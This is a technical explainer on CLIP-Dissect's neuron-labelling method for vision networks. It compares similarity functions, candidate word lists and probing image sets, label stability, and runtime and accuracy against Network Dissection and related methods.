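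*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes another way to discount words that fit everything, which is to subtract the similarity to an empty text template. The version of WPMI that Oikarinen and colleagues tested in 2025 uses the word's average score over the probing images as the prior. In both cases, a unit's label no longer depends on the other units.

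### The comparison on output units

Oikarinen and Weng used the final-layer test to compare the four functions on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives exact-match accuracy for four sets of probing images, with the 1,000 class names as candidates. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Probing images | Cosine | Rank reorder | WPMI | SoftWPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
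| CIFAR-100 | 8.50% | 36.30% | 23.80% | 46.20% |
| Broden | 5.70% | 57.50% | 47.10% | 70.50% |
| ImageNet | 15.90% | 89.80% | 87.00% | 95.00% |
| ImageNet and Broden | 11.40% | 89.90% | 86.90% | 95.40% |
| Average | 10.38% | 68.38% | 61.20% | 76.78% |

Cosine similarity does badly everywhere, but it is still somewhat informative. In a rerun published with the code, its top five words included the correct class for 43.8% of units on ImageNet images, compared with 98.9% for SoftWPMI.

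SoftWPMI beats WPMI by 8 percentage points on ImageNet images and by more than 22 on CIFAR-100, which lacks many of the classes. Collecting weak evidence from 100 images rather than 28 probably helps when the top images show only things that resemble the class.

SoftWPMI's advantage over WPMI depends on the candidate words. Oikarinen and Weng also ran the test with the 20,000 common words that CLIP-Dissect uses by default, measuring closeness with the mpnet sentence encoder. On ImageNet images, WPMI scored 0.530 and SoftWPMI 0.526. Across the four image sets, SoftWPMI averaged 0.453 and WPMI 0.448. There is little evidence that SoftWPMI chooses better labels than WPMI from this list.

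The comparison doesn't show that soft membership caused the gain in accuracy either, because the two functions also differ in the sharpness of the softmax (10 against 2), the number of images and the weight of the prior (1 against 0.6). Changing one of these at a time in SoftWPMI would separate the effects, but Oikarinen and Weng don't report such a test.

All these results come from output units, and Oikarinen and Weng also tuned WPMI's settings on output units. They don't specify which units they used to choose SoftWPMI's settings. A hidden unit that responds to a common texture may have thousands of relevant images, and one that responds to several unrelated things may need its top images split into groups. The best settings for such hidden units could be quite different from the best settings for output units.

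On ImageNet images, SoftWPMI's winning score also separates correct labels from wrong ones much better than the other functions' scores do, an advantage that appears only in the rerun. The code measures this as the chance that a correctly labelled unit has a higher winning score than a wrongly labelled one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result was 0.92 for SoftWPMI, 0.72 for WPMI, 0.64 for rank reorder and 0.48 for cosine similarity, which supports discarding labels with low SoftWPMI scores. On CIFAR-100 images the figure for SoftWPMI fell to 0.67, so the score is a much weaker guide to whether a label is correct when the probing images differ from what the network was trained on.

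### Functions used and compared since 2025

SoftWPMI is still the usual choice in work that builds on CLIP-Dissect, sometimes with a different cutoff. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), a study of vision transformers, replaces the fixed cutoff with one that adapts to each layer, because some units may not have a clear label. For CLIP's image encoder, this cutoff averaged 0.17, close to the original 0.16.

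Oikarinen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of similarity functions, covering 18 of them. They used units with known meanings from both vision and language networks, and tuned each function's settings on 5% of the units. Pearson correlation had the highest average score at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, while WPMI scored 0.80. WPMI also gave mixed results in their sanity checks, where its ability to tell a correct label from an overly general one depended on $\lambda$.

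These results don't show that CLIP-Dissect should switch to correlation. The comparison doesn't include SoftWPMI or rank reorder, and many of its concept scores came from human annotations, which are zero for most images. That probably explains why cosine similarity did so well there and so badly in CLIP-Dissect, where every image has a positive score for every word. Still, correlation has practical advantages. It needs no settings, and a unit's score doesn't depend on the rest of the layer. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), a paper on reconstructing what people see from their brain activity, uses correlation on 16,540 images to select a category for each unit and checks the choice on 200 others. It uses SoftWPMI to compare how brain-derived and visual features organise concepts.

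Correlation and the regression in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* use all the probing images, whereas SoftWPMI uses only the 100 that activate the unit most. Adding images to the probing set therefore makes the top 100 more extreme but doesn't give SoftWPMI more data per unit.

Oikarinen and Weng's code contains a function, absent from their published comparison, that subtracts each list's mean, cubes every entry and takes the cosine similarity. This uses all the images but lets the strongest activations dominate. In the six-photograph example, the first activation is 1.5 above the mean and the second is 0.5 above it, so after cubing the first is 27 times as large. Kulkarni and colleagues use a similar function to train units to match CLIP's predictions for chosen concepts. SoftWPMI would be unsuitable for this because it depends only on the order of the activations. A small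 change in an activation usually leaves that order unchanged, so the score provides no gradient for training.

Similarity functions can also be combined. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (2026) adapts CLIP-Dissect to name variables such as survey items, using a text encoder in place of CLIP. It ranks the candidates by SoftWPMI and by rank reorder, then averages the two ranks because the raw scores are on different scales.

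*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* gives formulas for how far a similarity score measured on a sample of images can be trusted. They cover several functions that treat a concept as either present or absent, including accuracy, the share of images on which the unit and the concept agree, and AUROC, the chance that an image with the concept activates the unit more than an image without it. For 50,000 images, 20,000 candidate words and 95% confidence, the formulas guarantee that the chosen word's accuracy is within 0.023 of the best word's. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, as each class does in ImageNet's validation set, the margin for AUROC is 0.74, which guarantees almost nothing.

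A function with a small margin can still be a poor one. If a unit is active on one image in 1,000, a word that applies to no image agrees with it 99.9% of the time. In the paper's simulations of such rare concepts, precision (the share of the images activating the unit that show the concept) and the overlap measure used in Network Dissection had much smaller errors than AUROC. The formulas don't cover any of the four functions in CLIP-Dissect, so a SoftWPMI label has no comparable guarantee.

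## Choosing the candidate words and the probing images

CLIP-Dissect chooses its labels from a list of candidate words, and its only evidence about a unit comes from the probing images. The list and the images are both easy to replace, so Oikarinen and Weng reran the final-layer test on ResNet-50 with several word lists and image collections, and found that both choices made a large difference.

### How the list limits the labels

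The table shows how close the labels came to the true class names for each of five lists of candidate words. The probing images were always ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

| Candidate words | Closeness (mpnet) | Closeness (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| Broden's concept names (about 1,200) | 0.4201 | 0.7393 |
| 3,000 common English words | 0.4161 | 0.7456 |
| 10,000 common English words | 0.4696 | 0.7661 |
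| 20,000 common English words | 0.5257 | 0.7900 |
| The 1,000 ImageNet class names | 0.9746 | 0.9902 |

Going from 3,000 to 20,000 common words clearly helps, but Broden's list does about as well as one more than twice as long. This is probably because most Broden names refer to something visible, whereas any list of the most common English words includes many like "however" and "policy".

The score jumps to 0.97 in the last row almost entirely because the right answer is on the list. The network, images and similarity function are the same as in the row above. With the class names as candidates, 95% of the labels are exact matches, which each score 1. The other 5% must average about 0.49 to give a mean of 0.9746. So the wrong labels from this list are, on average, no closer to the truth than a typical label from the 20,000 common words.

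Many ImageNet classes have names of two or more words, such as "sea lion", so a list of single words could never reach 1. A fairer comparison for the 20,000-word list would be how close its best word is to each class name. Nobody knows the right labels for hidden units in advance, so nobody can make sure those labels are on the list. For hidden units, 0.53 is therefore a more realistic guide than 0.97.

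When the right word is missing from the candidate list, CLIP-Dissect returns a substitute. For a unit that detects American Staffordshire terriers, "dog" would be true but vague, "bulldog" would be close but false, and "leash" would be misleading. A reader who sees only the label can't tell which kind of substitute it is, or whether it is one at all.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) met the same problem in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, where they approximated CLIP's image embeddings by weighted sums of a few word embeddings. Their vocabulary contained only one- and two-word entries, which can't name ImageNet species such as the red-breasted merganser. Adding the class names to the vocabulary made zero-shot classification from the approximated embeddings significantly more accurate.

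### Synonyms, levels of generality and prompts

Longer lists contain more near-duplicates. The 20,000 common words include plurals, and CLIP-Dissect has returned labels such as "kitchens" and "buses". If "bus" and "buses" get nearly the same CLIP score on every image, tiny differences decide which one becomes the label. This hardly matters to someone reading about a single unit, but it matters more when people count or search labels, because two units that detect the same thing can have different names.

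With 20,000 candidates and the default settings, synonyms take almost no softmax probability from each other, unlike "dog" and "puppy" in the earlier example.

Bhalla and colleagues pruned their vocabulary until no two entries' embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) took the first word from each set of synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database, and added the 20,000 common words, which gave 98,619 candidates. The common words will have brought some synonyms back. Using such a long list took little compute because they had trained a version of CLIP whose features activate on text as well as images, and they named each feature after the words that activated it most.

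Candidate words can also differ in generality. For one unit in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, CLIP-Dissect gave the label "chevrolet", Network Dissection gave "car" and MILAN gave "vehicles". All three could describe the same photographs. SoftWPMI's prior tends to favour the narrower word. Whether "chevrolet" is justified depends on how the unit responds to other makes of car.

*LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* describes a test that could settle such cases. It resembles the *CoSy* test, but compares generated pictures of the label with generated pictures of its siblings instead of ordinary control images. A language model lists the siblings, which are other concepts under the same broader term. For "golden retriever", one sibling is "pembroke", another breed of dog. For "chevrolet", the siblings would be other makes of car, and a score near 0.5 would mean that the label is too narrow. Random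 control images are much less useful, because a unit that detects cars in general would easily distinguish Chevrolets from images such as landscapes.

The wording of the text given to CLIP can also change the result. CLIP-Dissect uses bare words, which can be ambiguous, whereas a template such as "a photo of a crane, a type of bird" makes it clear that "crane" means the bird. But such templates suit nouns, and the common-word list contains many words that aren't nouns, which can produce ungrammatical text such as "a photo of a graduating".

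A template affects the labels only if it changes some words more than others. If it added the same vector to every text embedding, all of an image's scores would change by the same amount, and the softmax would cancel the shift. Oikarinen and Weng don't compare templates, so their results don't show how large the effect is.

### Where the words can come from

A list of common English words is a convenient default because it includes colours, actions and places as well as objects. CLIP-Dissect has produced labels such as "purple", "graduating" and "nursery" from such a list. It covers species and technical terms poorly.

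Another ready-made source is ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which the 1,000 ImageNet classes come. Its roughly 21,000 categories are named after WordNet entries and include many species and tools with multi-word names. It has few words for colours, textures or actions, so a unit that detects stripes would probably be named after a striped object. It also includes the names of the 1,000 classes, so a network trained on them would do well in the final-layer test for the reason already given.

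Captions offer a vocabulary closer to what CLIP has learned. Many versions of CLIP were trained on LAION, a large collection of images and captions from the web. Bhalla and colleagues removed LAION captions marked as unsafe, then took the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the rest. FALCON, another labelling method, also takes its words from LAION captions.

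When Bhalla and colleagues replaced this vocabulary with one that a language model had written for earlier work, both zero-shot accuracy and the fit to the original embeddings fell significantly on CIFAR-100. This is only indirect evidence about labelling units, because the task was to rebuild the embeddings of whole images, but it suggests that a vocabulary written by a language model can leave out a lot of what CLIP represents.

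Experts can write a word list for a specialised field, as in *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* for mammography. But a relevant concept may still be hard to recognise in images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues took concept names from Broden and trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from the features of a ResNet-18. The median average precision, adjusted so that rare and common concepts are comparable, was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes of Places365, which such concepts are often used to explain. The researchers recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes. For CLIP-based labelling, a similar precaution would be to drop words for concepts that CLIP can't reliably recognise in pictures.

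Instead of using a fixed list, one can have a model write candidates for each unit. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* arranges a unit's top images in a grid and asks GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, what they have in common. The paper's main argument against fixed lists is that they restrict the labels to what the user already expects. However, GPT-4V sometimes gave answers too vague to be useful, and it tended to refuse when the images had no obvious common theme. Refusing is arguably better than choosing a word anyway, because the unit may have no simple description.

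Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, used a captioning model to describe each top image and GPT-3.5 to condense the captions into five candidate labels. To test how much the free captions mattered, they replaced each one with whichever of the 20,000 common words CLIP scored highest for the image, and left the rest of the method unchanged. On ResNet-50's output units, closeness fell only from 0.4588 to 0.4465.

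Free captions therefore add little when each unit stands for a thing with a short name. In the middle layers, Bai and colleagues found that single words greatly limited what the labels could express, though they support this with examples rather than a score. Human raters also preferred the full method's descriptions to CLIP-Dissect's. On the output units, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.5233 with the same images and 20,000 words, higher than either version. That comparison is a bit unfair to the generated labels because the class names are short, and a longer phrase can be accurate without closely matching them.

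### Two-word labels

Some units need a label of more than one word, but 20,000 words form almost 400 million ordered pairs, and each pair needs its own text embedding and column in the concept-activation matrix. Oikarinen and Weng therefore combined only the 100 best single words for each unit, which leaves at most 9,900 ordered pairs per unit. Because different units have different top words, a layer with 2,048 channels could still require about 20 million texts. Oikarinen and Weng describe the results as promising but not yet consistent or efficient enough.

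This shortcut can miss a good pair such as "red bus" if one of its words, perhaps "red", is not among the unit's 100 best words. A side experiment by Bhalla and colleagues suggests that such losses may be modest. They joined two captions and found that CLIP's embedding of the result was roughly a weighted sum of the two captions' embeddings, with average weights of 0.59 and 0.47. If word pairs behaved the same way, two words that each score 0.25 on an image would together score about 0.27. A word scoring 0.25 followed by one scoring 0.15 would get only 0.22, less than the first word alone. A pair would therefore usually outscore its better word only when both words fit well. This is a rough guide, because the experiment used whole captions and the approximation was imperfect.

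The weighted-sum rule also explains which phrases belong on the list. The meaning of "hot dog" isn't a mixture of "hot" and "dog", so a search over good single words could easily miss it. Bhalla and colleagues removed two-word phrases whose embeddings were very similar to the average of their separate words, and kept the common phrases that added meaning beyond those words. The result is a fixed list of 5,000 phrases that every unit can share, but it misses rare combinations.

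A unit that responds to either dogs or cars would need the label "dog or car", but CLIP's embedding of that text may not represent the "or". *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) combines concepts logically outside the text encoder. The user specifies any concepts, a segmentation model marks where each one appears in the images, and the method searches for logical combinations of these masks that match the unit's activation map. This restores the location information that CLIP-Dissect discards, but it requires masks again, though a model now draws them instead of people.

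### How the images change the labels

To compare probing images, Oikarinen and Weng kept the word list fixed at the 20,000 common words. Closeness was 0.3664 with CIFAR-100's training images, 0.3945 with Broden and 0.5257 with ImageNet's validation images. Switching from CIFAR-100 to ImageNet raised closeness more than expanding the word list from 3,000 to 20,000 words did.

CIFAR-100's training set has 50,000 images, as many as ImageNet's validation set, so the number of images doesn't explain that gap. But CIFAR-100's images are only 32 by 32 pixels and show just 100 kinds of things. The network learned from ImageNet photographs, so ImageNet's validation images are much more likely to contain whatever a unit detects. Adding Broden's images to ImageNet's validation set changed closeness only slightly, to 0.5233.

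The probing images can lead to a wrong label even when the right word is on the list. Among the early units of ResNet-152, Oikarinen and Weng found one labelled "zebra" that probably detects stripes, and one labelled "underwater" that probably detects blue. Human annotators made the "underwater" mistake too. More pictures of striped shirts and wallpaper might help correct the "zebra" label, because they would activate the unit without fitting the word. A longer word list wouldn't help, because the common words already include "stripes".

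### Labels for things the images do not show

Surprisingly, CLIP-Dissect can sometimes label a unit correctly even when none of the probing images show the unit's concept. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, but using only its images, CLIP-Dissect gave the correct breed to 46 of the 118 ResNet-50 output units for dog breeds (39%) and the correct species to 22 of the 59 for birds (37%). These rates are not far below the 46.2% it achieved across all 1,000 classes with the same images. Guessing among the 118 breeds would give about one correct answer.

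In one example, CLIP-Dissect correctly labelled the units for the little blue heron and the great white heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This can happen because each unit is somewhat more active on pictures that resemble its class in colour, shape or background, even if they contain no herons, and CLIP gives such pictures a slightly higher score for the species' name. Each picture provides very weak evidence, but SoftWPMI adds it up over 100 pictures. Its prior also lets a species name win with low scores if those scores are unusually high for that name.

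The word list probably helped as well. The candidates must have included the full species names, and the ImageNet class names contain neither "dolphin" nor "dinosaur". If the candidates had been the 20,000 common words, "dolphin" might well have been chosen as the label, since it is on that list and describes the pictures better.

This result makes it harder to judge labels by looking at top images. Someone shown a set of dolphin photographs would reject the correct label, "little blue heron", and accept "dolphin", which is wrong for the unit. A match between a label and the top images is therefore good evidence only if the probing set contains the things that activate the unit most. Models that write labels from the top images have the same problem, because they are unlikely to propose a heron when given photographs of dolphins. Network Dissection can't find a concept that is absent from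 the probing set, since a concept with no masks has zero overlap with any activation map.

A mismatched probing set is still unsafe despite this result. CLIP-Dissect misnamed 72 of the 118 dog units and 37 of the 59 bird units. Such errors are easy to find on output units, but on hidden units nobody could tell which labels were correct.

### Beyond the strongest activations

Even a well-chosen probing set can give a narrow view of a unit. Oikarinen and Weng took the units with the highest SoftWPMI scores and randomly sampled images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% by activation. The labels generally fitted the top 0.1% well, but many images in the wider samples were only loosely related to the label. Labels for colours and other simple patterns fitted the wider samples better than labels for objects did.

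Part of this drop occurs because each class has few images. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs of each class, which is 0.1% of the set. A unit that detects one class perfectly would have only that class in its top 0.1%, but the class could make up at most 10% of its top 1% and 2% of its top 5%. Colours appear in far more photographs, so they don't run out as quickly.

The other images still activate the unit, but the label doesn't describe them because SoftWPMI's top 100 images are only 0.2% of this set.

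*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* illustrates the effect of the probing set's size by labelling ResNet-50 units with between 100 and 50,000 ImageNet images. Depending on the number of images, one unit was labelled "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage", and another "sculpture", "reptiles" or "python". The labels described the units more accurately as the number of images grew. With 100 images, SoftWPMI uses every image, including those that barely activate the unit. These are selected examples, so they don't show how many images are enough in general.

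### How much labels vary between image sets

The same paper's bootstrap comparison of CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection, which used Broden's images and concept names, also measures the instability. Each run draws images with replacement until it has as many as the original set. This leaves out about 37% of the images, so even a unit's most activating image is missing from more than a third of the runs. The table gives the average share of runs that produced a unit's most frequent label, and the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of the runs.

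| Network | CLIP-Dissect: share | CLIP-Dissect: labels | Network Dissection: share | Network Dissection: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 3.11 | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 5.93 | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 5.61 | 27.8% | 6.99 |

A typical CLIP-Dissect label is therefore one of several that slightly different images would have produced. Some of the alternatives will be near-synonyms, so the figures overstate how much the labels change in meaning. But all the samples came from a single collection and the list had only about 1,200 words, so I expect new images or a longer list would produce more variation.

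Ramaswamy and colleagues compared two collections of probing images, though with Network Dissection instead of CLIP. They labelled the units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, both parts of Broden. Of the 123 units that had a clear label both times, 60 received very different labels according to the main text, and 69 according to the fuller table in the appendix. One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and another changed from "washer" to "bicycle".

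Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether the labels differ because the 69 units respond to both things and each collection happens to show only one. Only 7 units matched both labels well enough to pass Network Dissection's usual threshold. The collections are also very different. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's, and Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

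In Network Dissection the words come with the annotated images, so changing the collection also changes the available labels, which could explain some of the disagreement. With CLIP-Dissect, the images can be changed while the words stay fixed. Oikarinen and Weng did this on output units, and the labels still became much worse with unsuitable images.

Even small changes to the same images can alter the labels. According to *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023), adding slight random noise to the images changed more than 17% of Network Dissection's labels and more than 40% of MILAN's descriptions in a late layer of VGG16, an older convolutional network.

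### Practical rules

The best-supported rule is to probe a network with images like those it was trained on. To check the match, Ramaswamy and colleagues run the probing images through the network, retrain only its last layer to reproduce the network's original predictions on them, and measure how often it succeeds. For the Places365 network, the retrained layer succeeded 63.7% of the time with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k. For a bird classifier probed with held-out images from its own dataset, it succeeded 89.3% of the time. A low figure suggests that the images don't cover what the network has learned.

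A broad word list is usually a better starting point than a short one, and it should include the specialised names that the network is likely to need. The statistical cost of extra words is small. For the accuracy measure discussed earlier, the guaranteed margin of error depends on the number of words $M$ and images $N$ as

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. With 50,000 images and $\delta=0.05$, cutting the list from 20,000 words to Broden's 1,198 reduces the margin only from 0.023 to 0.021, whereas using four times as many images would halve it. The formula doesn't cover SoftWPMI, and it ignores the nuisance of synonyms, so pruning near-duplicates is still worthwhile.

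Anyone who plans to rely on particular labels should resample the images and keep all the labels that come up often. This is fairly quick because the network and CLIP have to process each image only once. On ConvNeXt-Base, 100 resamples took 65 seconds with Broden's names, on top of 212 seconds for computing the activations. With 20,000 words, they took 349 seconds on top of 278. A stable label can still be wrong, because resampling can't detect that the right word is missing from the list or that the whole image collection is unsuitable.

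Testing labels on new images is a more independent check, because it can expose a label that fitted the probing images by accident. Bai and colleagues generate ten pictures for each candidate label and prefer the candidates whose pictures activate the unit most. In a test on 200 ResNet-50 units, this step raised the average human rating from 3.84 to 3.97 out of 5, but didn't improve it in the earliest of the four layers. They also add crops of the most activating regions to the probing set, so that a unit that responds to a small detail isn't judged only by whole scenes.

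Comparisons between networks need to use the same candidate words and probing images for each network. Otherwise, a difference in the labels may come from the words or images rather than the networks.

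## Speed and accuracy compared with segmentation-based dissection

Oikarinen and Weng built CLIP-Dissect to do the same job as Network Dissection without its annotated images. Network Dissection labels a unit by checking whether the image regions where it is active overlap with those where a concept appears. This takes far more computation than CLIP-Dissect's comparison of one number per image, but it uses location, which CLIP-Dissect discards.

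### Network Dissection step by step

For *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) first assembled Broden by merging several annotated image collections. Its labels cover 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels have a mask marking the exact pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

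The method runs the network on every Broden image and collects the activation maps of unit $k$. It then finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the values in these maps exceed, counting every position in every image. Next it enlarges each map to the size of the masks and keeps the pixels above the threshold, which gives a region $M_k(x)$ for each image $x$. Finally it compares these regions with the masks $L_c(x)$ of each concept $c$ by intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the combined area:

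$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums include only images that have labels of the same category as $c$, such as colours or parts. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the label if its IoU exceeds 0.04.

In this invented example, a unit responds to the snow in two photographs of huskies, each with 100 pixels.

| | Unit's region | "dog" mask | Overlap with "dog" | "snow" mask | Overlap with "snow" |
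|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 10 | 30 | 1 | 60 | 9 |
| Photograph 2 | 12 | 25 | 1 | 50 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 55 | 2 | 110 | 20 |

For "dog", the combined area is 22 + 55 − 2 = 75 pixels, so the IoU is 2/75, or 0.03. For "snow" it is 20/112, or 0.18. The unit gets the label "snow", and "dog" falls below the cutoff. Whole-image scores for the same two photographs could not show which label fits the unit, because both photographs contain a dog and snow.

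An IoU cutoff of 0.04 is stricter than it looks, because the activation threshold limits a unit's region to about 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept covers 10% of the pixels, a unit that is active only inside the concept can reach an IoU of at most 0.05. Broden gives every pixel one of 11 colour names, so a colour covers 9% of the pixels on average. A colour that covers more than 12.5% can hardly ever pass the cutoff, however reliably a unit detects it.

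### Machine-drawn masks and logical formulas

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) replaced the human-annotated masks with the output of a segmentation model, which assigns concepts to pixels. This let them use unannotated probing images and 1,825 concepts. They also raised the share of positions above the threshold from 0.5% to 1%, which doubles the highest IoU a unit can reach for a large concept.

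The segmentation model's own masks had a mean IoU of only 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts, so a unit's low score may partly reflect bad masks. One unit in a scene classifier had an IoU of just 9.0% with "airplane", yet a threshold on its activation separated ImageNet's airplane photographs from the rest with 85.6% accuracy, averaged over the two groups. As Oikarinen and Weng point out, this version of dissection still needs pixel-level annotation to train the segmentation model, and it can only use concepts the model has learned.

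*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended the approach from single concepts to logical formulas such as "(dog OR cat) AND NOT grass". The program combines the concepts' masks pixel by pixel and computes the IoU of the result, so a formula can describe a unit that responds to several unrelated things. There are far too many formulas to try them all, so the usual solution is a beam search, which keeps a few of the best formulas, extends each with every other concept, and again keeps only the best.

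La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, counted 53,775 new formulas that beam search must score for each unit when using Broden's masks. The search extends 15 formulas with about 1,195 concepts and three connectives (AND, OR, AND NOT). They also developed a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula under the same restrictions. Beam search had returned a different formula for 9% of units in a ResNet-18 and 39% in a DenseNet-161. For the affected ResNet units, the guaranteed search raised the average IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077.

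### Runtimes

Oikarinen and Weng timed four methods on one Tesla P100 GPU as each labelled all 3,904 units in five layers of ResNet-50. The last column shows the time per unit, which is the total time divided by the number of units.

| Method | Five layers | Per unit |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 3 min 50 s | 0.06 s |
| MILAN | 55 min 30 s | 0.85 s |
| Network Dissection | over 4 hours | over 3.7 s |
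| Compositional Explanations | far over 14 hours | far over 13 s |

CLIP-Dissect was about 14 times as fast as MILAN and more than 60 times as fast as Network Dissection. Oikarinen and Weng say it was more than 200 times as fast as Compositional Explanations, but the real ratio is probably much larger. La Rosa and Gilpin measured 5,929 seconds per unit for that method's plain beam search on Broden. At that rate, 3,904 units would take 268 days.

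In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) narrowed the speed gap with a heuristic that estimates which formulas are worth scoring. In their tests, it cut the time to 102 seconds per unit and found the same formulas. At that rate, the five layers would still take more than four days, though CLIP-Dissect's single-word labels are much simpler than formulas.

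### Where the saving comes from

CLIP-Dissect encodes each image and each word only once. With 50,000 images and 20,000 words, it needs 50,000 passes through CLIP's image encoder, 20,000 through the text encoder and 50,000 through the network under study. Comparing every image with every word to fill the concept-activation matrix is a minor part of the total computation. It takes a billion dot products between embeddings of 512 numbers, or about 0.5 trillion multiplications, whereas running ResNet-50 on all the images takes about 200 trillion, at about 4 billion per image.

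SoftWPMI differs from Network Dissection mainly in the amount of computation per unit. It uses only a unit's top 100 images, so it reads 100 × 20,000 = 2 million scores. Network Dissection processes the unit's activation map for every image in Broden, which contains 63,305 images according to *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025). With masks of 112 by 112 pixels, enlarging and thresholding these maps involves 794 million pixels per unit before any comparison with concepts.

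Adding a new word also takes much less work with CLIP-Dissect than with the original Network Dissection. CLIP-Dissect computes one text embedding and 50,000 dot products with the stored image embeddings, whereas Network Dissection requires new hand-drawn masks.

### Memory

The billion entries of the concept-activation matrix take up 4 GB as 32-bit numbers, which fits on most current GPUs. Using 16-bit numbers would halve the memory needed.

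A program with less memory can keep only the 70,000 embeddings of 512 numbers, which take about 143 MB, and recompute the rows for a unit's top 100 images when it needs them, at 8 MB per unit. Pixel masks take much more space. Storing a full mask for each of Broden's 1,197 concepts on every image, at 112 by 112 pixels and one bit per pixel, would take about 119 GB, though in practice a program can skip the many empty masks.

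### Accuracy on the same units

The fairest comparison of accuracy covers the 267 Places365 output units whose class names appear in Broden. Oikarinen and Weng gave both methods Broden's images and concept names, but only Network Dissection used the annotations. CLIP-Dissect named 155 of the 267 units exactly (58.05%), compared with 117 (43.82%) for Network Dissection. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

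Oikarinen and Weng consider this test favourable to Network Dissection because Places365 and Broden overlap so much. However, Network Dissection was also at a disadvantage because it cannot use location information on output units. Its fixed threshold probably hurt it too, since the top 0.5% of Broden is about 317 images, whereas a scene name applies to only 38 images on average. SoftWPMI suits such rare concepts better because it uses only the top 100 images and gives the most weight to the highest-ranked ones. I therefore read the result as good evidence that CLIP-Dissect is better at naming scene detectors, but not as evidence about units that respond to a small part of an image.

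In a second experiment, Oikarinen and Weng took the unit in ResNet-50's last hidden layer that contributed most to the predicted class for each image, and guessed the class from that unit's label alone. The guess was correct for 10.28% of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels and 3.36% with Network Dissection's. The vocabulary may explain much of the difference, because CLIP-Dissect's list of 20,000 words has more terms close to ImageNet's class names than Broden does.

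### What masks still provide

Masks help most when two concepts usually appear together. Nearly every photograph of a cat also shows its legs, so whole-image scores for "cat" and "leg" are hard to tell apart, but the masks cover different pixels. Masks could also help correct the label "underwater" for a unit that detects blue, because a mask for "blue" also covers skies and shirts.

The advantage is smaller for textures because Broden's texture labels have no location. Broden's images of textured surfaces still help, but CLIP-Dissect could use them too.

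Labels can be poor even when the evidence about location is good. Bau and colleagues asked people to judge Network Dissection's labels for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, counting only units for which people had found a clear meaning. The raters accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% for descriptions written by people. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor first-layer result to the limited range of colours and textures in Broden. CLIP-Dissect can sometimes label a unit correctly without evidence about location. For example, it correctly identified an early unit in ResNet-152 that responds to text in images, which MILAN missed.

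The activation map of a unit labelled by CLIP-Dissect may not show the named concept. Kuroki and Yamasaki tested this on ResNet-50 by taking the four units that best matched each Broden concept and comparing their maps with the concept's masks. Their score is 0 for a random region and 1 for a perfect one. Even when they kept only the best of the four maps, the score passed 0.5 in 27% of cases for colours, 22% for objects, 20% for materials and 11% for parts.

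### Cheaper ways to restore location

Kuroki and Yamasaki's own method, CE-FAM, combines the maps of many channels. They train a small network to predict CLIP's image embedding from the classifier's activations, then use its gradients to work out how much each channel contributes to a concept. This requires one training run on ImageNet but no masks. The share of cases above 0.5 rose to 44% for objects and 19% for parts, but fell to 11% for colours. CE-FAM locates concepts but doesn't name individual units, so it is more a complement to CLIP-Dissect than a replacement.

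CLIP itself can also be used to locate concepts in an image. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) draw a small red circle on one part of an image, compute the image's CLIP scores, and repeat this for every cell of a grid. The scores form a rough map for each concept. A 7-by-7 grid needs 49 passes through CLIP's image encoder per image, or 2.45 million for 50,000 images. Akash and colleagues use the maps to name directions in a layer's activations, with a separate list of 25 concepts for each class. In principle, one could also compare such maps with a single unit's activation map, using the same number of encoder passes.

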